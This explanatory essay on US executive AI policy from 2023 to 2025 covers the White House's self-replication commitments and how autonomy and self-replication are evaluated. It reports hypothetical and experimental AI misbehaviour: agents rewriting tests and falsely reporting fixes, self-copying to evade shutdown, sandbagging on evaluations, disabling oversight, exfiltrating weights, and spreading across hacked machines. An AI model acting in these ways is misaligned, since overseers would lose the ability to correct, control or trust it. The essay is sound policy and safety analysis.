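# Misuse and loss of control in US executive AI policy, 2023 to 2025

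## Misuse, loss of control and the tools of presidential AI policy

Between July 2023 and July 2025 the White House, first under Joe Biden and then under Donald Trump, issued documents on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They concern general-purpose models, which are large systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, that companies train on broad data and then put to many uses, including work as "agents" that run software and take actions for a user. Most of the dangers described involve people misusing a model, for example to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The documents also cover, usually more briefly, harm that a model causes without anyone asking for it, under names such as self-replication (a model making working copies of itself) and evasion of human control. Judging how seriously the government took that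 possibility requires knowing what these terms mean and what a president can compel people to do.

### Four words for trouble

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause. For example, a man who has lost his job gets a coding agent to break into his old employer's payroll server and wipe it. An accident is harm that nobody wants, caused by a system that has no information that it is doing harm. An agent told to free up disk space might delete a clinic's patient records because nothing in the data available to it marked them as the only copy. Misalignment is a gap between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users intended. For example, a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, but training has rewarded the agent for passing tests, so it rewrites the tests until they pass and reports the bug fixed. Loss of control is a situation in which people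 can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent that manages a firm's rented servers might copy itself to accounts the firm does not know about and keep running after the engineers have switched off the original.

Misalignment can cause loss of control, but most misaligned behaviour never comes close to it. The programmer with the doctored tests, for example, can read the code and undo the change. A plainer term for the cases in between is autonomous misbehaviour, meaning any harmful or unauthorised action by an AI system that no user or developer asked for. The term covers both the deleted records and the doctored tests, and using it doesn't require a theory of what happened inside the model.

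In a real incident, misuse, carelessness and misalignment are hard to tell apart. Suppose an agent breaks into a supplier's database and takes its price list. The user may have told it to. Or the user may have wanted only a price comparison, and the agent tried a password it found in an old email without registering that it belonged to someone else. Or the user may have wanted the comparison, but the supplier's site refused access, and the agent exploited a flaw in the site, against its instructions, because that was the quickest way to finish. The supplier's security staff would see the same intrusion in each case. To tell which it was, they would need the user's instructions and perhaps a record of the model's reasoning.

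In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort such cases by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse it is the user, in misalignment it is the AI system, and in mistakes there is no adversary. Each category calls for different remedies. A developer counters misuse by vetting users, watching for suspicious requests and guarding the model's files from theft. To counter misalignment, it has to treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. Ordinary testing and staged release deal with most mistakes. The categories can overlap, as in the researchers' hypothetical example of a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

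Reducing one risk can also increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse; a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do what a malicious user wants. They think this conflict is avoidable in principle, but a government that has addressed misuse cannot assume it has also addressed misalignment.

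Loss of control is the least settled of the four terms. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reviewed the existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and found no consensus that policymakers could use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey for governments, uses a narrower definition, in which a system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Apollo proposed a scale with three levels, which *Signals in the Noise* (2026) summarises. "Deviation" causes harm that falls short of national consequences, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can be contained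 with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent. *Signals in the Noise* also notes that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically counts, so loss of control happens daily under the widest definition, although it has never happened under the narrowest.

Loss of control does not have to result from misalignment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), someone could design or instruct a system to undermine human control, in which case the loss of control begins as misuse. Institutions might also come to rely on AI so heavily that they can no longer make decisions without it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a case in which no one intends harm, but many automated systems compete for energy or money so fast that they drain the supply before people can intervene.

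### What a model can do and what it tends to do

AI researchers distinguish between a model's capabilities and its propensities. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and propensities as the model's behavioural tendencies. The paper gives the example of a model that knows how to guide someone through making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so.

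This distinction was available to policymakers from the start. In May 2023, two months before the first company pledges, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test for both misuse and loss of control. It listed nine dangerous capabilities. Weapons acquisition and cyber-offence would plainly help a terrorist or a criminal. Situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, would be more useful to a misaligned system evading its overseers. Self-proliferation meant breaking out of the local environment, earning money, buying cloud computing with it and running further AI systems there. Separate "alignment evaluations" would test for tendencies, such as resisting shutdown or pursuing goals that nobody gave the model.

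As a rule of thumb, the same researchers proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. This rule is attractive to a government because a tester who finds that a model can penetrate well-defended networks learns something about both what a hacker could do with it and what it could do unasked, without having to decide which is more likely. If the model cannot penetrate them, the tester does not need to ask whether it would. Shah and colleagues base one kind of safety argument on this inability.

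That argument weakens as models improve. Once a model can do most of what is on the list, capability tests always come back positive, and safety depends on how the model behaves and on its environment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young therefore expect propensities to matter increasingly. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) objects to the term "dangerous capabilities" because its use often conflates what a system can do with the dangerous things it does. On this view, writing malware is a general skill put to harmful use, and a tester who looks only for the listed dangers may miss harm from abilities that seem innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the deployment environment as a third condition for loss of control. For example, a customer-service chatbot with no access to cloud servers cannot copy itself to them, whatever its capabilities or propensities.

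Propensity is much harder to measure, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) finds that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities. One easy method is to ask the model what it would do. A tester describes a scenario in which a company will retire the model tomorrow, mentions that the model has access to the file system, and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young compare this with what an agent would encounter in a real office, where the news of its replacement sits in one email, between chat messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy, and nobody asks it anything. The model's answer to the tester is weak evidence of how it would act in the office.

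According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models also now regularly recognise evaluation prompts, and in some experiments they scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that a high score would bring restrictions. A model's propensity to underperform can therefore distort the measurement of its capabilities, so testers cannot safely study one and ignore the other. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

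### What a president can compel

An executive order is a president's written instruction, usually to the executive branch. It has the force of law only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on power delegated by Congress, as Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021), a Congressional Research Service guide. Most orders direct officials and affect companies indirectly. Biden's Executive Order 14110 (the "2023 order") largely fit that pattern. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to produce guidelines for safe development and testing. The order's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included evasion of human control as an example of risk, but the definition imposed no duties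 by itself.

Orders are also easy to undo. George H. W. Bush issued one in April 1992, Bill Clinton revoked it the next February, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in 2009. Congress can protect an order's terms from revocation by writing them into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. It did not do so for the 2023 order, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office.

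A national security memorandum differs from an executive order mainly in name and in how it is published. The Justice Department's lawyers concluded in 2000 that the label does not change a directive's legal effect. A memorandum appears in the Federal Register only if the president decides that it has general applicability and legal effect, so the form suits instructions that are partly secret. A memorandum can direct government laboratories to test models, but it cannot by itself compel a company to hand over a model.

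The Biden White House turned to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War statute, for the power to compel companies. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, describe its three surviving parts. Title I lets the president require companies to put defence contracts ahead of other customers. Title III pays for new production through loans and purchases. Title VII includes section 705, which lets the president demand information from people and companies, by subpoena if necessary, when administering the Act requires it. The Commerce Department holds this power by delegation and mostly uses it to survey industries. Under the 2023 order, companies building especially large models would have to disclose details of their training, cybersecurity and safety-test results, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023).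 Section 705 lets Commerce compel these disclosures, but not forbid a model's release or order a developer to fix it.

Some critics thought even asking for information went too far. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, argued that the order stretched the statute beyond its text and history. The dispute is mainly about the condition in section 705 that the information must be necessary or appropriate to enforcing or administering the Act, which deals with industrial supply for national defence. On a narrow reading, the government may only find out whether factories can deliver. The broader reading draws support from Congress's decisions to widen the Act's definition of national defence to include terrorism, natural hazards and other emergencies.

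The power also has an expiry date. Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service does not list section 705 among the few exceptions. The expiry date was 30 September 2025 when Biden signed the order. By August 2026 it was 30 September 2026, according to the Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). After that, the government was still using the Act to provide up to $150 million in support to oil refineries, as the US Department of Energy announced in *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026).

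The other tools bind no company by themselves. An agency that wants binding rules generally has to propose them, take public comment and cite a statute that authorizes them. Guidance skips most of these steps but lacks the force of law. A company hoping to sell to the government still has reason to follow it, and a contract can make it compulsory. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge risks little except embarrassment. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to further weaknesses in the voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the government, which did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other leading developers. A strategy document, such as the AI Action Plan of July 2025, sets out what an administration intends, and agencies act on it with whatever powers and money they have.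 A summit declaration is a political statement by several governments rather than a treaty, and no court would enforce it.

### The agencies

The White House, meaning the president and his staff, writes the orders, memoranda and strategies and assigns the work. The Commerce Department regulates exports and holds the section 705 power to demand information. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance and houses the government's AI testing centre, which was called the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until it was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, whose staff have the classified knowledge needed to test a model on nuclear weapons. The National Security Agency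 (NSA), part of the Defense Department, gathers signals intelligence and defends the government's most sensitive networks.

### Main documents, July 2023 to July 2025

- **21 July 2023:** Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- **1 November 2023:** The United States joins the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, in Britain.
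- **21 May 2024:** The United States joins the Seoul Declaration at the second summit.
- **26 July 2024:** NIST publishes its risk profile for generative AI and a first draft of guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models.
- **29 August 2024:** AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **11 September 2024:** Commerce publishes a proposed rule on reporting by developers of advanced models.
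- **24 October 2024:** Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI.
- **20 January 2025:** Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148.
- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
- **11 February 2025:** The United States declines to sign the statement of the Paris summit.
- **3 June 2025:** Commerce announces that AISI will become CAISI.
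- **23 July 2025:** The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.

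## The July 2023 company commitments and their line on self-replication

On 21 July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight promises at the White House about how they would build and release AI models. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the full text. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks with each other and with governments, protect their model weights, reward outsiders who found flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. They also promised to study societal risks and build systems to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. One line under the testing promise concerns models that copy themselves. It is the clearest reference to autonomous misbehaviour in the text.

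### Which models, for how long, and who checks

The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which then consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and a few others. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this excluded any new model no better than GPT-4, and seemed to exclude more specialised systems too. He also thought that the seven signatories included most of the organisations able to build frontier models, so the narrow scope was less of a loophole than it looks.

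It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it meant the date of release, these promises did not cover a new model that only matched a rival's existing one, however dangerous the rival's model had turned out to be.

The companies also tied their detailed testing to "major public releases". That makes sense for misuse by customers, who need access to a model to misuse it. It suits self-replication less well, because an unreleased model working as a coding agent inside the company might have access to the servers it would need to copy itself.

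The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and set no other end date. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* that the promises had no enforcement mechanism and no common series of tests. Axios reported in *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) that the White House could not give a timeline for companies to report on their own progress or for anyone else to check it. Officials called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and said that new laws would be necessary.

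### The line on self-replication

The testing promise concerns red-teaming, which is structured testing that deliberately looks for a system's flaws and dangerous abilities. In designing it, the companies would give "significant attention" to five matters:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making it easier to design, acquire or use a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
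- what can happen when systems interact or use tools, for instance if they can operate machinery
- "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'"
- harm to society, for example from biased or discriminatory output

The weapons entry is about help that a system gives to a person, and so is most of the cyber entry. The self-replication entry does not specify a person being helped, so it covers a model that copies itself unasked as well as one that does so on a criminal's instructions. It therefore includes autonomous misbehaviour, but it covers only whether a model can copy itself, not whether it is inclined to. A company could satisfy it by telling a model to copy itself and seeing whether it succeeded. Two months earlier, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed testing for resistance to shutdown and the ability to recognise a test, but neither is on the list.

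Almost all of the text around the self-replication line concerned other subjects. In the document's opening statement, the White House defined safety as including the assessment of "potential biological, cybersecurity, and societal risks", and mentioned preventing misuse under security. The heading of the testing promise referred to misuse, societal risks and national security, "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". It did not name self-replication, which could only fall under "other safety areas". The public fact sheet did not mention self-replication.

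Early readers differed on whether the self-replication line was worth mentioning. Writing for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, Ee and O'Brien named cybersecurity and biosecurity as the priorities in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* and did not mention self-replication. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, listed self-replication alongside biological and cyber risks in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*.

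Like the opening, the research pledge that follows the list focuses more on misuse than on loss of control. The companies promised to continue work on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs, and on the robustness of AI systems "against misuse". Interpretability might help with either danger, because an engineer who could read a model's internal workings might notice that it was hiding something, whether or not a user had asked it to. Robustness against misuse makes it harder for a user to get around a model's safeguards, but does nothing about a model that goes wrong without such a user. Elsewhere the companies promised to advance "AI safety research", which could include work on keeping models under control, but they did not promise that work specifically.

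### What the line leaves open

The companies gave no definition of self-replication that would settle whether an agent has self-replicated or merely followed installation instructions in a simple test. In such a test, a tester puts an agent on a rented server that holds a copy of the agent's own weights, gives it the password to a second server, and tells it to set up a working copy there. Under the stricter notion in Shevlane and colleagues' paper, the agent would also have to break out of its environment and earn the money for the second server. The companies also did not agree on a test or on a success rate that should cause concern.

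Ee and O'Brien observed that the commitments never explain how red-teaming should inform the decision to release a model. The people making that decision might not have to hear the results, and outside experts might test an early version that later training changed. A company could find that its model copies itself easily and still release it without breaking the commitments.

The weapons and cyber entries have these gaps too, but testers in those areas could draw on existing fields. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said the risks on the fact sheet were not primarily AI problems, so earlier work on them would help. Testers studying whether a language model could set itself up on new servers had much less earlier work to use. The public had no assurance of seeing the results, since the companies promised to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities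 only as far as was responsible.

There appears to be no public account of how the line on self-replication got into the commitments. OpenAI described the process as "coordinated by the White House" and reprinted the commitments without explaining where any of them came from. According to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*, Biden, Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials drew up the terms in consultation with technology leaders, which fits what the White House disclosed about its meetings. Harris and Biden had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and a further meeting, held at the companies' request, was about cybersecurity. AI researchers were discussing self-replication by then, and Shevlane and colleagues proposed testing for it in May, but this is not evidence that the line came from their paper.

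### Later signatories and the G7 code

Eight more companies signed on 12 September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the new text, repeats the self-replication line word for word but makes two important changes around it. The promises now covered models more powerful than the signing company's *own* best model, which brought in companies well behind the frontier. In exchange, they had to attend to the five matters only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The exception is reasonable for Stability AI, which is known for image generators, but it also let each company decide for itself that self-replication was irrelevant before testing for it.

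Apple signed the commitments in July 2024, as it prepared to release its own AI features. Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, called them "the cornerstone of responsible AI innovation" in Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024). He also conceded that the White House could not do some things with executive authority, and that Congress would have to act.

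By then the line on self-replication had already spread beyond the United States. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies that includes the United States, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Inflection AI, one of the July signatories, welcomed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on the White House commitments, and a comparison of the texts supports this.

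| | July 2023 | September 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Above the industry frontier | Above the company's own best model | "Advanced AI systems" |
| **Attention to listed risks** | "Significant attention" | "Significant attention", where relevant | "Attention", as appropriate |
| **Self-replication** | Capacity of models to copy themselves | Same wording | Risks from models copying themselves "or training other models" |
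| **Response to a bad result** | None specified | None specified | "Appropriate mitigation" |
| **Outside checks** | None | None | Governments to propose monitoring tools |

The G7 governments weakened the White House text's demand for attention to risks, but they added that developers should address the risks they find, "whether accidental or intentional". That phrase comes closer than anything in the July text to stating that harm need not be caused by a person. The reference to training other models is harder to interpret. Developers routinely use one model to produce training material for another, so read literally, it covers ordinary practice. The governments did not specify which kind of training worried them.

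In *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, the Australian technology publication *Information Age* took the line to mean that the G7 code tacitly endorses the view that AI may threaten humanity on the scale of nuclear war. That reading seems too strong. The line is one of seven entries, among them privacy and disinformation, and the G7 asked developers to examine the risk but did not estimate its size. The code is also voluntary guidance, and the governments expressly left each jurisdiction free to implement it in its own way.

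### What the companies could show for it

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on their conduct. The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

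The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

The companies' average score on red-teaming was 35%. Seven had documented internal red-teaming that met the researchers' standard and eight had documented external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for covering all five areas on the list. Gaps on self-replication were one reason others did not. The researchers found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for it, and Microsoft's testing framework omitted it along with model autonomy more generally. Google fell short on tool use instead.

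The researchers gave Anthropic credit for self-replication by citing its red-teaming on national security, weapons, and trust and safety, none of which is self-replication. The credit is still probably fair, because under a different indicator they recorded that Anthropic had published results on "autonomous replication" for its Claude 3.5 model.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. As Wang and colleagues point out, a company may have run tests without publishing them, and most of the commitments didn't include a promise to publish. This defense is weaker for red-teaming than they allow, because the companies also promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures publicly as part of that commitment. A company has a better defense if the promise didn't cover the model that was scored. The researchers scored each company on its flagship model, which for Microsoft was the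 fairly small Phi-4. Microsoft could plausibly reply that the July promise did not apply to Phi-4 because it never exceeded the industry frontier.

The study also found little public evidence on the security of model weights, where at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The companies promised to protect the weights with thieves and disloyal employees in mind, but tight limits on access would also make it harder for a model to copy itself outside the company's systems. Some silence is understandable, since publishing detailed security measures would help attackers.

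Even the high scores can't show that the pledge changed the companies' behavior, since *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* suggested in 2023 that they might already be following most of the provisions. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report publicly what they did for each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, partly so that outsiders can tell what was new.

### The pledges since January 2025

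Trump's revocation of the 2023 order left the company pledges in place because they had never been part of it. Wang and colleagues state that the pledges "were not undone". It is less clear whether they have expired under their own terms. The companies did not specify whose regulations would replace the pledges, so one with European business might argue that the EU's mandatory AI Act already has.

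In early 2025, All Global News' *Anthropic Removes Biden AI Policy Commitments* reported that Anthropic had taken down material about the pledges. It also reported that several companies had said in November 2024 that the election had not changed their commitments. Taking down the material did not withdraw Anthropic's pledges, and later in 2025 Wang and colleagues still cited an Anthropic page that matched the company's commitments to its actions as a model for the industry. Pressure on companies was more likely to change than the commitments themselves. After the election, Prem Trivedi, policy director of New America's Open Technology Institute, told FedScoop that he expected the new administration to put much less pressure on companies to be open about their training methods and how they had considered the risks of their models.

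## How companies tested for self-replication and autonomy, and what they found

In early 2023, before making any commitments to the White House, OpenAI gave a pre-release version of GPT-4 to a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The team tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. OpenAI discussed the work in GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's risks and test results. The team later became METR, an independent organisation that tests models. METR and the British government's AI Security Institute have since produced much of the public evidence on what models can do without human help.

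### How an autonomy evaluation works

Evaluators usually split self-replication into parts and test each one. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists four abilities a model would need: making money, turning it into computing power, installing itself on new systems, and noticing when a strategy has failed and trying another. The researchers called this combination "autonomous replication and adaptation". They left out escaping from the developer's servers because they wanted a standard that would still apply if thieves stole the model's weights.

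The evaluators then write tasks that call for one or more of these abilities. For each task they prepare a computer and any accounts the model needs, write the instructions, and decide in advance what counts as success. A program called scaffolding carries out each action the model chooses on the computer and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next action. The run ends when the model submits an answer or gets stuck. In the 2023 tests, a person watched each run and simulated anything that shouldn't happen for real, such as a reply from the target of a scam email.

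Evaluators also need to choose a threshold for passing, and the right one depends on the purpose of the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of self-replication tests from 2025, reports how likely a model is to succeed at least once in ten attempts. That measure makes sense if a single success would be dangerous, but it would be far too lenient for a company deciding whether to trust the model with its payroll.

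The UK AI Security Institute expects its benchmark to support safety arguments that a model probably can't self-replicate if it fails a task necessary for self-replication despite good tools and repeated attempts. But a model can also fail because the scaffolding was poor or because it didn't really try. The institute saw some models report a task as finished without taking any action, and others refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

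A model that passes every task separately may still fail to replicate itself. If self-replication took ten steps and a model had a 90% chance of completing each one, it would complete all ten only about 35% of the time, assuming that failures were independent and the model couldn't retry. Outside a test, it would also have to avoid being noticed.

Neither result shows what a model would tend to do on its own, because the testers tell it what to do. The 2023 evaluators also replaced an agent's refusals with a sentence agreeing to help and let it continue from there, ten times in a single run. One agent's standing instructions gave its ultimate goal as getting and keeping control of as many resources as possible, so if it pursued resources, it was doing what it was told.

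### GPT-4 and Claude in 2023

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each 12 tasks. The agents succeeded in 9 of the 48 runs. All four found a password on a computer's file system. The best agent also made a phone call through an online service, listed the day's most-read BBC articles and looked up an Austrian election figure on Wikipedia. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which ranged from counting the dogs in a picture to retraining a small language model.

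Most of the failures were mundane. One agent was told to use a scam email to obtain the login of a student who had agreed to take part. Over more than a hundred actions, it researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing copy of the university's login page and ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong thing. Another agent had to make sure that its own scaffolding program would restart after a crash. It issued a command that would have shut down both the program and itself if the real program had been running on the machine.

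The researchers concluded that these agents were far from being able to replicate and adapt on their own. They were much less sure about future agents, which might improve with better scaffolding, a larger model or further training. They had some evidence that further training helps. The agent built on the pre-release GPT-4 completed one task, while a similar agent built on the released version completed four. OpenAI had trained the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, which had apparently also made it better at autonomous work. The comparison is only suggestive, since each agent attempted each task once.

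In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test for self-replication and autonomy. Anthropic later published its results, but Wang and colleagues' study found gaps at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

### The British benchmark

*RepliBench* is the most thorough public attempt to measure the parts of self-replication. Its 20 evaluations contain 65 tasks and cover four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, getting money or computing power, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The institute ran the tests in closed environments and simulated outside services where it could.

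The institute tested seven models. In 15 of the 20 evaluations, the best model had a more than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, this was true in nine evaluations. Models did well with orderly interfaces designed for customers, such as the websites of cloud-computing providers. They failed completely at a simple bank-style identity check and struggled to set up agents that would keep running. The institute expected the identity check to become easier soon because image generators had improved since its tests.

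According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The institute still judged that models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. Models were weakest at the later steps.

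It is less clear what the scores imply about models acting unasked. The UK AI Security Institute defines self-replication as a model copying itself "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but its benchmark gives models tasks to complete. The institute notes that even a perfect score would not mean that a model would try to replicate spontaneously, and says it has seen no evidence of one trying. However, its *RepliBench* announcement cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights elsewhere to pursue goals they had been given or trained to have. The institute inferred that lack of ability may do more than lack of motive to prevent self-replication outside the laboratory. If so, rising scores matter a great deal. But those experiments put models in situations designed to draw out such behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how often it would occur in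 ordinary work.

### Claims that small models had already done it

In December 2024, before the British benchmark existed, Pan, Dai and colleagues reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, could already replicate themselves. The versions tested had about 70 billion parameters and were weaker than the leading commercial systems of the time. The researchers also reported that the models could use this ability to avoid shutdown and to create a chain of copies, and they warned of an eventual "AI species" that would collude against people.

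These results are hard to reconcile with those of other evaluators, who had found more capable models unable to complete even some of the component tasks. A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), attributes the difference partly to method. Earlier evaluators had tested the component tasks separately, while the follow-up's researchers tested self-replication from beginning to end, though they said this required the same abilities.

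Both sides could be right, because they set different requirements for self-replication. If it means that an agent starts a second working copy of its model without human help, it is largely a software installation problem, which a 70-billion-parameter model could plausibly solve. The British institute also tests whether the agent can pay for the computers, pass identity checks and keep its copies running when people want the computers back. A model might be able to start a copy but fail most of these other tests.

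Llama and Qwen are also easier cases than GPT-4 or Claude because anyone can download their weights. A successful copy therefore doesn't show whether a model could get its weights out of a company's protected servers. An extra copy of Llama also adds little to the danger if thousands of people already have one. The prediction about a hostile AI species requires models that would replicate unasked and could survive attempts to remove them, and the ability to copy files and launch a program doesn't show that a model meets either condition.

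There is also no agreed scale for measuring self-replication. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, uses five tasks to produce a single "R-score" and offers its own formal definitions as a standard for the field. An R-score can't simply be converted into a percentage on the British tests.

The research group Palisade tried a harder version of the task in May 2026. It told agents to break into a chain of machines, set up a model on each and continue from there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time, as The Decoder reported, while Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, succeeded about 5% of the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. For them, the test measured the ability to spread another model, which is closely related to self-replication and may concern network security staff more.

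Some press coverage treated the results as a milestone. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, quoted the researchers as saying that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". But Palisade had built the target machines to be vulnerable, and the experiment tested only whether agents could self-replicate when instructed to. Experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals giving that instruction than about a model acting on its own. They saw the results mostly as evidence about misuse, although the test was devised to study autonomous behaviour.

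### Measuring autonomy by the length of a task

METR has meanwhile put much of its effort into the broader question of how long and difficult a technical task a model can complete alone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the "50% time horizon". A model has a time horizon of one hour if it would succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person one hour, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

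To calculate it, METR pays professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on every task six times and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is

1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Real results are lumpier. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, then measured at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest.

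The estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Range (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

On these figures, the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The older set of tasks gave 165 days over the same period, so the rate depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes. The same proportional increase in the horizon also may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems.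 Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A time horizon is at best indirect evidence about self-replication. The tasks used to measure it are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. An agent that does them well might still fail when it has to deal with a suspicious bank clerk. The time horizon does measure the ability to keep working through a long technical job, which is roughly where the agents of 2023 failed.

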